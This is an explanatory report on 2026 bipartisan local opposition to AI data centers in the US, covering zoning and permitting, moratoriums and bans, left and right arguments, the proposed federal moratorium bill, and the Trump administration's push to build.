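# Cross-partisan opposition to AI data centers in US communities, 2026

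## How data centers became a dispute in American towns

Opposition to data centers became a national political issue in the United States in 2026. A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data, and technology companies are building very large ones to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Trump administration wants the companies to build quickly to keep the country ahead of China. Many people who live near the proposed sites want the companies to stop, including ranchers who voted for Donald Trump as well as environmental campaigners and democratic socialists. Cities and counties make most land-use decisions, so the dispute has mostly taken place before town councils and zoning boards.

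### What an AI data center needs, and why it went rural

Data centers have been around for a long time and mostly went unnoticed. *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a guide from the University of Michigan's Graham Sustainability Institute, defines them broadly enough to include any room that houses computing equipment, even a closet in a small business. The current disputes are about "hyperscale" centers, which hold more than 5,000 servers, can cover millions of square feet, and serve customers all over the country from a single township.

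AI made data centers much bigger. It runs on graphics processing units, chips that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, an American Planning Association briefing (Nichols, 2025), reports that older hyperscale centers typically connected to the grid at 20 to 50 megawatts. Utilities now receive requests for single campuses of 300 to 1,000 megawatts. A 300-megawatt campus running around the clock uses as much electricity in a year as about 250,000 homes. Recent projects have taken 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, so a campus that size would cover roughly 150 to 450 acres.

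Developers have two main ways to remove heat from a data center. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity but a lot of water. Closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same liquid, use little water but more electricity, and they currently cost more. When a town insists on saving water, the data center will therefore usually need more electricity.

A developer needs a big parcel, a transmission line with spare capacity, fiber-optic cable and sometimes a water source. Until recently that meant building in cities. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, found that 87% of operating centers were in urban areas but 67% of planned ones were in rural areas. About 39% of the planned centers were in counties that had none. Some of these may never open, because the "planned" category includes land that developers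 are only holding. *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* (2026), from a trade publication, attributes the shift mainly to the availability of power, which now matters more to developers than latency, the delay in moving data to users. Nichols adds cheaper land and cooperative local governments as reasons.

Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026 alone, according to the Associated Press article *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). Much of that money was going to places where zoning codes had never mentioned data centers and where planners had to treat them as a kind of warehouse or light factory.

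### How a project gets approved

No single national procedure exists, and the order of the steps varies, but most large projects go through something like the following.

Data center developers start by looking for land close to existing substations, because running a power line across other people's property means negotiating with each owner, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* explains. Sometimes a broker takes an option on a parcel (a right to buy it later on agreed terms) before a developer does and offers it to data center companies, a practice that Wicks describes in a newsletter on the business. The developer usually sounds out the electric utility at this stage too. Residents have no role in any of this and seldom hear about it.

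Developers typically work through proxy companies and often ask local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026). In Bessemer, Alabama, the mayor, the mayor's chief of staff and the city attorney all signed agreements covering a $14.5 billion proposal and so would not answer residents' questions about it, News From The States reported. Tucson officials signed a five-year agreement with Amazon that was not made public for two years. Such secrecy is standard practice when governments recruit companies. But it means many residents first learn of a project after their own officials have discussed it for months, which partly explains the anger at the first public meetings.

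The third step, getting permission to use the land, is usually the decisive one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center rebellion is here, and it’s reshaping the political landscape* describes how this played out in Sand Springs, a city next to Tulsa, Oklahoma. The city annexed 827 acres of farmland miles outside town, which brought the site under its authority, and held secret talks with a technology company. It then needed a public hearing and a vote to change the zoning from agricultural to industrial. Hundreds of voters turned up at community meetings. The city manager, Mike Carter, promised to name the company before the hearing and said the project would almost certainly dominate the city's tax base.

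A hearing like that happens only if the project needs a discretionary decision. Where the code allows data centers "by right", a developer who meets the ordinary zoning and building rules needs only administrative approval, and Nichols warns that neighbors may not find out until the bulldozers arrive. If the project needs a rezoning or a special use permit, elected or appointed officials must hold a public hearing and can reject the project or negotiate its terms. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) lists site plan reviews and development agreements among the tools counties use to set conditions on infrastructure and long-term operation.

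A data center's power supply depends on decisions made outside the town. The utility has to agree to serve the site, and state regulators may have to approve the contract. Michigan's Public Service Commission can attach customer protections to these special contracts, but it has no say over where a data center goes or whether anyone builds it.

State environmental agencies regulate water use and air pollution. In Michigan, a landowner needs approval before running pumps that can draw 70 gallons a minute or more. Backup diesel generators can require a federal Clean Air Act permit in areas with poor air quality, and Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* warns developers that getting one often takes longer than local approval. Outsiders can challenge these decisions, but they usually need lawyers. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's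 approval of well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI, arguing that officials had skipped public-notice procedures.

The tax exemption comes last, or sometimes first. State legislatures waive sales tax on equipment, as Michigan did in December 2024, and that waiver drew hyperscale developers to the state. Local governments may separately cut property tax, which gives residents another vote to fight over. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters backed a measure requiring voter approval before the city offers a data center developer any tax incentive.

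Residents thus have the most power at the rezoning or permit hearing, midway through the process, and very little when the developer picks the site. They can gain some influence by changing the rules before anyone applies. Sierra Club (2026) advises members to press for a county data center ordinance, which typically goes to a planning commission and then to the county's supervisors, with public comment at both.

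### Refusals, pauses and bans

News reports often fail to distinguish between three different ways of stopping a data center. One is for a council to refuse a rezoning, which blocks a single project on a single piece of land. The council in Chandler, Arizona, did this unanimously in 2025. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, co-founder of an industry coalition, had urged the city to accept the project or risk having the federal government push it through. The refusal didn't change Chandler's rules, so another applicant could still try.

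A moratorium stops all data center approvals for a limited time, usually so that officials can write rules. Coweta County, Georgia, chose 180 days, the minimum that the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends. Officials cannot keep renewing a moratorium forever. Michigan courts have upheld moratoriums only when they were reasonably short and governments adopted them in good faith to address a specific harm. The city of Wixom is facing a legal challenge over its moratorium. Even a moratorium that might not survive in court can stop a project, because developers in a hurry may go elsewhere, as happened in Howell Township.

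Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date. Voters in Monterey Park, California, passed the country's first ban by popular vote in June 2026, with 86% in favor. Groton, Connecticut, first adopted a one-year moratorium on centers above 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500. Bans carry more legal risk in some states. Michigan law forbids zoning that totally excludes a land use for which there is a "demonstrated need" in the area, and no court has yet decided whether a hyperscale data center meets that test.

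Most local governments end up restricting data centers without banning them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a 2026 guide for local governments, reviewed 42 local measures and found 14 moratoriums and 23 zoning ordinances. Local governments usually paused new data centers first, then classified them as industrial, required a special permit and set limits on noise, water and distance from homes. A town that has restricted data centers may therefore still be willing to host one.

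Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks these disputes, counted more than 530 counties and municipalities with restrictions or bans by August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported that "at least 100" localities had moratoriums. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the first count is broader and the second is a minimum. Neither is a count of permanent bans.

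### From late 2025 to September 2026

The backlash was already visible in conservative areas at the end of 2025. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted an activist saying that candidates of both parties in one county now had to oppose data center expansion to run at all. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium, and Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, organized a letter from advocacy groups demanding one.

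Green's *Welcome to the Data Center Election* reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth nearly $130 billion between January and March 2026. That total includes delayed projects that may still go ahead. The first clear electoral punishment came in April, when voters in Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000, ousted all four council incumbents seeking re-election after the council approved a $6 billion data center, according to E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*. Later that month, Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium because the bill did not exempt one project with strong local support.

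Monterey Park voted for its ban on June 2. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Four days later, demonstrators protested around the country. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. That month Texas, which has a Republican governor, became the second state to order a pause, according to PBS NewsHour's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. On September 1, voters in Independence, Missouri, recalled a councilman who had supported tax incentives for a data center.

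### The OtherWords column and what others were writing

The next day OtherWords, which syndicates opinion columns, published Sonali Kolhatkar's *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (2026). Kolhatkar argues that a race to develop AI, championed by Trump, has set off a surge of construction that almost nobody wants nearby. In Kolhatkar's account, data centers take up rural land, use "inordinate" amounts of water, consume power, pollute the air and add heat to a warming climate. They also represent an AI industry that is gambling with the economy and may be inflating a bubble. Kolhatkar writes that opposition has sprung up in every part of the country and that hundreds of organizations have joined a new Stop Data Centers Coalition. The column concludes that the country needs a national moratorium, and that states and towns should press on while partisan gridlock in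 Congress and Trump's support for AI companies block one.

Kolhatkar relies on links to news reports and research, a list of state and local restrictions, and an interview with Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch, which is campaigning for the moratorium. Meyer, the only person quoted, accuses the companies of "basically offering open bribes to governments at all levels". The subtitle lists jobs and electric bills among the things under threat, but the column gives no figures on either. Its headline is about Americans coming together, which the column supports by describing how widely the opposition has spread, without breaking opinion down by party or quoting any Republican opponents.

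In August, a Heatmap Pro poll asked 2,045 registered voters about a new data center near where they live, and three-quarters opposed it. Kolhatkar describes this result too broadly in writing that three-quarters of Americans surveyed "say they oppose data centers", because someone can oppose a data center nearby without opposing one in the next state. Heatmap's earlier polling does suggest wider opposition, since it reported that a majority supported a nationwide halt to new construction.

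Other writing from those weeks also shows broad opposition. LeBeau (2026), reporting on the Independence recall in *United in Opposition*, described a bipartisan response that was drawing political novices into local politics. Green, a climate journalist, cited a Washington Post analysis of 4,300 posts and newsletters, which found that Republican politicians' messages about data centers had turned sharply negative over six months, as Democrats' had the year before. But Green wrote that the politicians now competing to sound skeptical do not agree on what to do.

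The Citizens Research Council was much less alarmed in a brief for Michigan officials published the day before Kolhatkar's column. It said fears about electric rates and blackouts had "some basis" but were "often overstated", noted that state agencies already regulate air and water, and told local governments to spend their limited time on zoning, noise and light. It also thought a town that wants the property tax revenue could reasonably approve a hyperscale center, provided it gets the developer's promises in a binding agreement.

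## The case against data centers, from the left and from the right

Kolhatkar's call for a national moratorium comes from a campaign that environmental groups began in 2025. Many of the rural conservatives who fill the same hearings have other concerns, such as farmland, water and a county's right to run its own affairs. Some see the federal government as a greater danger than any developer.

### What environmental and progressive groups fear

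Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) makes the fullest progressive case, much of it about the climate. Gas supplies more than 40% of the electricity that US data centers use, and coal another 15%. The group worries about old plants staying open. In 2025, owners postponed or cancelled 60% of the planned retirements of oil, gas and coal plants on the PJM grid, which serves about 65 million people in the eastern United States. Companies are also developing more than 220 gas facilities, partly to supply data centers. Gas plants can run for decades, so a few years of hurried building could commit the country to emissions for much longer.

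People near the sites breathe some of that pollution, and progressive groups say developers do not spread the sites evenly. Their main example is Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI installed dozens of gas turbines without permits near a neighborhood with four times the national cancer rate. In Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Myaisha Hayes of MediaJustice says developers disproportionately target low-income communities, communities of color and rural communities. Hayes extends to rural areas an old argument about polluters and poor city neighborhoods.

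Opponents also object to the companies themselves. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* calls the buildings sites of "corporate extractivism", meaning that a company takes a town's land, water, electricity and tax revenue and gives little back. On this view, secrecy agreements and tax breaks are normal business practice because the companies are rich enough to out-bargain local officials and spend heavily on elections. In Food & Water Watch's *Comprehensive Report Lays Out Case for Nationwide Halt on New Data Centers*, New York City's chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America calls the buildout "tech colonization" and says the infrastructure is "being built to be used on us".

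Some opponents argue that AI is a financial bubble. AI companies are building for customers they do not have yet. Bain & Company, a consulting firm that AI Now cites, estimated that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the buildout pay. That is more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies also finance one another. Food & Water Watch points out that Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, which spent much of it on Microsoft's computing power. OpenAI promised Oracle $60 billion a year, though its own revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. Other companies borrow through separate legal entities that keep the debt off their own books, or borrow against chips that lose value when better ones appear.

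Residents as well as investors could lose money if data centers fail. Utilities build plants and power lines for the data centers they expect, and if those centers never open, or close early, the remaining customers may have to pay for the equipment. AI Now adds that pensions and retirement savings are exposed, and Food & Water Watch fears a public bailout. The weakest part of the argument is its evidence that businesses do not want AI. That evidence includes a 2025 finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that 95% of companies were getting no return on their AI investments, but the technology has improved a great deal since then.

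Fear of losing jobs to AI gives the campaign a reason to oppose even a data center that runs on clean power and uses little water. *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a letter to Congress from Food & Water Watch and other groups, cited an AI executive's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Food & Water Watch's later report was more careful, giving estimates of job losses that ranged from 1 or 2% of US jobs over 20 years to a quarter of them by 2030.

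The fear of job losses is hard to reconcile with the fear of a bubble, because AI that can do the work of half the country's junior office staff should attract paying customers. Both fears could come true if employers lay people off hoping for savings that AI then fails to deliver. Food & Water Watch suggests something close to this when it calls AI a "convenient scapegoat" for layoffs. A campaigner could also treat them as two different futures, either of which would be a reason to build more slowly.

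### The campaign for a national halt

A town that refuses a data center may still be affected by one built elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes this as a collective action problem, which towns cannot solve by acting alone. A new center can raise bills for all of a utility's customers, including those in towns that had no say. Developers who meet resistance can also build nearby instead. AI Now cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same people because they breathe the same air. If local refusals mainly push projects toward places with weaker rules, only a national rule will stop them.

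The Memphis example also supports a more modest conclusion, because a regional rule covering both sides of the state line would have applied to that project. But no regional body there has the power to make such a rule, and elsewhere the next suitable site might be several states away.

Food & Water Watch says in its *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026) that it was the first national organization to call for a full halt, in October 2025. More than 230 groups signed its letter to Congress that December, and more than 520 signed another on June 11, 2026. That same day, it helped launch the Stop Data Centers Coalition, which uses the resources and members of national groups to support state and local fights.

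The coalition's coordinating committee has eight member organizations, including Our Revolution, a progressive political group, and Third Act, which organizes older Americans. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) credits another member, Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition, with helping communities stop at least a dozen projects. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and its allies have won at least 17 local moratoriums.

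The coalition, which calls itself "broad, diverse, and powerful", brings together health, faith, labor and environmental groups from almost every state, but the national organization is mostly an alliance within the left. The signers of the December letter included two chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America, four Green Party bodies and a Democratic city committee. None had "Republican" or "conservative" in its name. Some signers, such as Nebraska's Save Rural America, may well have conservative members, and the coalition supports local campaigns that do.

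Its members also differ on what a halt is for. The coalition's slogan is "No New Data Centers!", while Third Act wants moratoriums to allow the "necessary time to get it right". Wenonah Hauter, the founder of Food & Water Watch, said in March that nobody had yet determined "if – not how" the industry can operate safely. Food & Water Watch wants the halt to last until the government has written full rules for data centers and AI. It also wants an end to all subsidies and to federal attempts to override local decisions. A pause for writing rules ends when the rules are done, but a pause to determine whether the industry can operate safely at all could become permanent.

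### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

Sanders introduced the campaign's bill in the Senate in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data center in two ways. A site of any size counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each. Almost any large new center built for AI would fall under the bill.

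From the day the bill became law, nobody could build or upgrade such a center, and work already under way would have to stop. The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and that ensured the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
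- New data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each center.
- New centers get no government subsidy and create union jobs.

The moratorium would therefore continue until Congress had also regulated AI itself, even if a town got everything it wanted on noise, water and electric rates. The bill's 16 findings also emphasize AI. Most are warnings from technology executives and researchers, and only one describes a data center, Meta's campus in Louisiana. Sanders presented the bill as a way to stop "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" from deciding the country's future, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Residents who backed the bill only to get a quieter site or a fairer electricity contract would also be supporting a much broader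 effort to regulate AI.

Opponents of a pause warn that companies would build abroad, so the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The ban would not stop a country that makes its own chips from building data centers. To reduce secrecy, the bill would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each center's water, energy, emissions and jobs, along with the center's agreements with governments.

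PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Brookings found little enthusiasm for it among Republicans, or among Democrats who do not want to fall behind China, but noted that Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has supported a moratorium in her state.

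### What rural and conservative opponents want to protect

Rural opposition often starts with a particular piece of land. In Kentucky, a developer offered one family $26 million for half of its 1,200-acre farm, or about $43,000 an acre. Delsia Bare turned it down and told a reporter, "Stay and feed the nation." *The Small-Town Revolt Against Big Tech* (Etelson, 2026) also describes how such prices make it harder for farmers to expand. Aaron Nichols, who grows vegetables near Hillsboro, Oregon, would like another 30 acres, but speculators are holding the land, hoping for a huge payout.

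Some conservatives turn this into an argument about national food security. The Blaze's *Data centers are a hidden tax on your burger* quotes Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins, who called the country's ability to feed itself "a national security issue", and asks why government policy favors projects that use up farmland. The blogger Andy Masley disagrees, arguing in *Data center land use issues are fake* that the country has plenty of land and should have much less farmland than it does. His argument seriously weakens the claim about food security, but it doesn't address the problem facing Nichols, who needs land near an existing farm.

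In the dry West, water can matter more than land. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer from a pecan-growing family, ran as a Republican for the county commission in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, partly because of Project Jupiter. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that farmers there already have to cut back on water and that the state's largest reservoir stood at 1.3% of capacity in August. Barncastle Salopek fears that if farmers must compete with big companies for the remaining water, the companies will win. People who worry about water do not always oppose data centers themselves. A Cheyenne resident quoted in *Why There's A Growing Opposition to Data Centers Across Rural America* (Madison, 2026) was "not against data centers per se" and wanted only to protect the water.

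These opponents value local control because they see it as protection for everything else they care about. The conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz makes this argument in The Blaze's *Big Tech colonization is real*, using "colonization" in much the same sense as the New York socialists. He writes that profits leave town while the costs stay, and that zoning hearings are the last places where ordinary citizens can stop a project. He praises Frederick County, Maryland, for limiting data centers to 1% of its land. He most fears that Congress will take the zoning power away.

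The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rural Texas data center opposition is scrambling conservative orthodoxy* (2026) reported that nearly half of Texas's roughly 248 proposed data center projects are in unincorporated areas, where residents cannot use zoning to block them. Conservatives in rural Texas now want the state to give them a way to defend themselves against these projects, which is an unusual request for them. One opponent, who had warned an adviser to Governor Greg Abbott, said, "Texas is red because of rural Texans, and we need to be listened to".

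Conservatives object to the secrecy as much as progressives do. A Missouri mother writing in Public Discourse (2026), a conservative journal, attended a rezoning hearing that ran until nearly midnight with a ten-month-old in a carrier. She asked which businesses would use the two proposed centers and what they would do there, and nobody answered. She also noticed that the developers' representatives, many of them flown in, wore good suits, while the residents wore denim and flannel.

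Opponents resent both rich outsiders and the politicians who help them. The Blaze accuses the establishments of both parties of having "largely sided with Big Tech against communities". At a council meeting in La Pine, Oregon, a person in a red Trump hat suggested that data center companies choose small towns because the people there are easier to manipulate.

Republican politicians have picked up these complaints, usually more briefly. McFarland (2026), in *Chuck Gray Hammers Data Centers, Clashes With Host At U.S. House Forum*, reported that Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, repeatedly raised data centers at a candidates' forum in Sheridan. Two weeks later, Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In an ad, Gray said Silicon Valley could build its "liberal empire" elsewhere. A Facebook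 post attacked "woke Big Tech surveillance state data centers". The argument behind these slogans is that the companies dislike people like Gray's voters and could use data centers to watch them. Ocasio-Cortez also fears surveillance, but by the immigration agents of a Republican administration.

Other well-known politicians have said less. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has expressed concern about unregulated AI construction (Tran, 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*). The New Republic reported that Byron Donalds, whom Trump endorsed for governor of Florida, pledged to protect the state's families from data centers. In June, Texas's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, spoke at a forum held by Matagorda County Against Data Centers. Clayton Tucker, the Democratic candidate for Miller's office, also spoke there, according to a photograph in Talking Points Memo's *‘Real, Actual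 Villains’*.

### Two conservative arguments worked out in full

*The Server Farms of Mammon*, an essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, begins in Mercer County, Kentucky, where more than 200 people packed a meeting about a proposed 555-acre data center. It compares data centers with the fracking boom, which brought rural towns brief prosperity and then left them with damaged roads and strained water supplies. The essay argues that data centers repeat this pattern on a larger scale and with a smaller return, since they use up farmland, water and power while the wealth goes elsewhere. In its view, conservatives should object because they believe in stewardship and in defending particular places.

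The essay argues that they should object to the terms of the deal. It draws on the "high places" of the Old Testament. God condemned these hilltop shrines for the worship and tribute they attracted, not for their stones. The essay describes a data center that repaid its neighbors as "a storehouse". It therefore proposes a levy on the computing and power that the largest companies use, modeled on Wyoming's and Alaska's taxes on minerals. The money would go directly to households and towns near the sites. Companies would also have to supply their own electricity and hire American workers first.

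The essay also proposes replacing the local veto with national rules. Mercer County's objectors would get protection for their farmland and water and a share of the revenue, but they could no longer block data centers. According to the essay, people who share in the benefits would be "far more likely to support responsible buildout". Many might, but the Kentucky family's refusal of $26 million suggests that no amount of money would persuade others.

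The essay in *Public Discourse* starts from similar loyalties but reaches a different conclusion. It says that many people in the writer's town oppose what data centers do as well as where they go, because AI could change how people work, think and talk to one another. Technology companies present that future as inevitable, and the essay argues that rural Americans are right to refuse it. It quotes Pope Leo XIV's warning that machines which imitate human voices and faces intrude on human relationships. No levy or closed-loop cooling system would meet this objection. On AI itself, the essay is closer to Sanders than to the one in *The American Mind*, which argues that the United States should beat China.

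### The two cases side by side

| Question | Environmental and progressive groups | Rural and conservative opponents | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the costs? | Nearby residents, especially poor and minority ones, and everyone who pays an electric bill | Host towns and farm families | Largely shared |
| Who gains? | Technology billionaires and shareholders | Silicon Valley and distant owners | Shared |
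| Did anyone ask residents? | No, because officials sign secrecy agreements | No, because developers hide who will use the site | Shared |
| Should taxpayers help? | No subsidies at all | Many resent tax breaks; The American Mind wants the companies to pay towns | Mostly shared |
| Is AI itself the problem? | Yes, without strict regulation | Yes for Public Discourse; no for The American Mind | Conservatives disagree |
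| Who should decide? | Congress first, then each community | County boards for Horowitz; national rules for The American Mind | Conflict |
| Where should power come from? | Sources that do not worsen climate change | Gray backs coal, oil and gas; others want companies to build their own plants | Conflict |
| May a farmer sell to a developer? | Only where the public permits a data center | Property owners' rights pull both ways | Conflict, mostly among conservatives |

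The objections in the first three rows are enough for both sides to attend the same hearing and support the same vote against a rezoning. People can hold these objections without taking a position on climate change or AI. Agreement becomes harder when opponents have to say what should happen instead.

Supporters of a national ban and supporters of local control disagree less than it appears about who should decide. Horowitz wants to protect a county's power to refuse a data center, which a national moratorium would not affect. The Sanders bill would require a community veto once the pause ended, and AI Now wants any federal law to keep stricter local rules in place. But a moratorium would override towns that want a data center. A consistent believer in local control has to defend their right to accept one, which the national campaign cannot do. Some environmentalists would defend that right.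 Ken Winston, a lawyer for the Nebraska Sierra Club, told Weissert and Montoya Bryan that data centers are "going to happen somewhere" and that communities should be able to turn them down.

Energy divides opponents on the left and right more deeply. Gray opposes data centers but supports coal, and thanked Trump for backing "our big, beautiful coal industry" in the same Facebook post that attacked data centers. Cowboy State Daily's *Coal Industry Frustrated With GOP Candidates Who Want To Kill Data Centers* (2026) reported that Wyoming's mining industry was frustrated by such opposition because the industry credits data centers' demand for electricity with reviving coal. Food & Water Watch agrees that data centers are reviving coal and wants them stopped partly for that reason.

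Opponents on the left and right can share a complaint about electric bills but want opposite remedies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, says Congress should allow "no more data centers" unless technology companies build their own power supplies. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would require new centers to use power sources separate from the grid, according to ArcaMax. Food & Water Watch calls this approach a "delusion". It argues that extra demand raises the price of power wherever the plant is, and that a plant that leaves the grid stops helping to pay for the lines. Many of the private plants would burn gas, which conservatives living nearby may also dislike. At a meeting in Tyler, in conservative East Texas, residents complained of having to live in a "gas cloud".

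The debate over landowners' right to sell is mainly among conservatives. The Daily Wire's *Why Conservatives Shouldn’t Fall For The Left’s Data Center Scare Tactics* describes a seventh-generation Virginia farmer in tears over a developer's eight-figure check, and attacks any politician who would use a moratorium to block such a sale. Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation Nebraska farmer who opposes the buildout, told Weissert and Montoya Bryan that losing so much farmland "should scare everyone", but that an offer of $40,000 an acre, about four times the usual price, "would be hard to turn down".

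A farm family writing in the Washington Examiner uses property rights to argue against a data center. Two developers want to build a 1.2-gigawatt campus on 450 acres beside the family's farm, on land that the law reserves for farming. The family says that changing the rules now would betray people who relied on them. This is a strong argument against rezoning, because the seller never had permission to build a data center there. It is a weaker argument for a moratorium in a place that already allows data centers, or in a Texas county with no zoning, because a moratorium there would take away a right the owner already had.

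### The charge of "not in my backyard"

Supporters of building data centers often dismiss this opposition as NIMBYism ("not in my backyard"), meaning that people enjoy the benefits of something but want someone else to live next to it. The charge is sometimes true in one sense. Elena Schlossberg, who leads a Virginia group against data centers, began a decade ago by trying to stop Facebook from building next to her property. Gray used an ad to tell Silicon Valley to build somewhere else.

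Opponents reply that the charge assumes a bargain they were never offered. People put up with a power plant or a sewage works because the whole community uses it. Schlossberg, interviewed in *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds* (Roytburg, 2025), calls the public utility a "social contract" of this kind and says the data center industry "blew that up". Kerwin Olson, who runs Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition, describes companies asking local boards for tax breaks and zoning exceptions to build "a $3 billion box that creates maybe 30 jobs", while residents wonder what is in it for them. "We are anti sacrifice zone", the protester Megan McDonough said at the Pennsylvania capitol, according to The New Republic.

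The reply is most convincing from people who do not want data centers in anyone's backyard, including the national campaign and the writer in *Public Discourse*. It is also convincing from Winston, who would give every town the same right to refuse. If nearly every town used that right, the result would be close to a national ban that no legislature had voted for. The reply is less convincing from Gray, whose ad offers other states no such protection.

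Some critics of the opposition say outsiders are stirring it up. Fox News reported that environmental donors had given money to groups fighting data centers, but added that it was unclear whether the donors meant it for that purpose. Food & Water Watch calls claims of Chinese involvement "laughable" and says people with rising bills do not need anyone to explain the problem to them. Donors can pay for organizers and lawyers, but it is harder to see how their money could explain a Kentucky family's refusal to sell its farm.

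*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), from the free-market blog Truth on the Market, firmly opposes moratoriums and calls some of the resistance exaggerated and "plainly hostile to growth". But it accepts that residents have real complaints and are entitled to ask about noise, water, bills and tax breaks. It also admits that the biggest companies "do not always strike defensible bargains".

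## The Trump administration's case for building fast

President Trump agrees that towns should bargain harder with technology companies, but he wants them to accept the data centers. "Make the deal," he told communities at a news conference on November 20, 2026, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026). "They have plenty of money. Take it." His administration argues that the country needs data centers to stay ahead of China and that host towns will prosper.

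### Why the administration wants speed

The White House made the national argument in July 2025, in a policy document called *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan argues that the country that can build and power the most computing will lead in AI and gain the economic and military advantages that follow. It identifies electricity as the United States' greatest weakness, because the country's energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Washington can respond by cutting delays at home. In a passage that TechTarget quotes, the plan blames environmental permitting and other rules for making it "almost impossible" to build fast enough.

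Supporters also warn that computing power will go abroad if Americans refuse to host it. IFP, a think tank that wants special zones for AI computing, points out that Middle Eastern governments are offering AI companies cheap power and money from sovereign wealth funds. The state-owned Bank of China has committed $140 billion to AI data centers for Chinese firms. IFP argues that building at home would let American companies keep more of the profits and help American intelligence agencies protect the most advanced systems from theft. Chris Backemeyer, a Democratic congressional candidate in Nebraska and a former State Department employee, told Weissert and Montoya Bryan that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates offering to host data centers for the United States "scares the bejesus out of me".

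Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that AI needs data centers just as cars needed highways before they could change the country. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), he accepts that blocking data centers "may preserve some land in the short term", but says that over time the country would lose investment and opportunities and become less able to compete in technologies that matter for its security.

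The House speaker, Mike Johnson, has called a federal pause on construction a "dangerous prospect". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum likened a halt to raising a "surrender flag" to China, and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed, Fine Day Radio reported. Two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, made a similar case in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026). The argument about competition with China therefore appeals to some Democrats too, though Trump has pressed it hardest.

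### What Trump has told towns

In August 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, Trump began to defend data centers more often and more bluntly. He said at the White House that if he were a mayor or governor, he "would absolutely want it because the jobs are enormous", and that the taxes were enormous too. Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026) noted in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* that nobody in a competitive race was using that message. Trump conceded that week that data centers needed "a little public relations help".

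On August 31 he wrote on social media that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor", while those that accept them would have "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". He called the industry a "Golden Goose" and said its opponents would have only themselves to blame for killing it. He also wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", in a post quoted in ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026).

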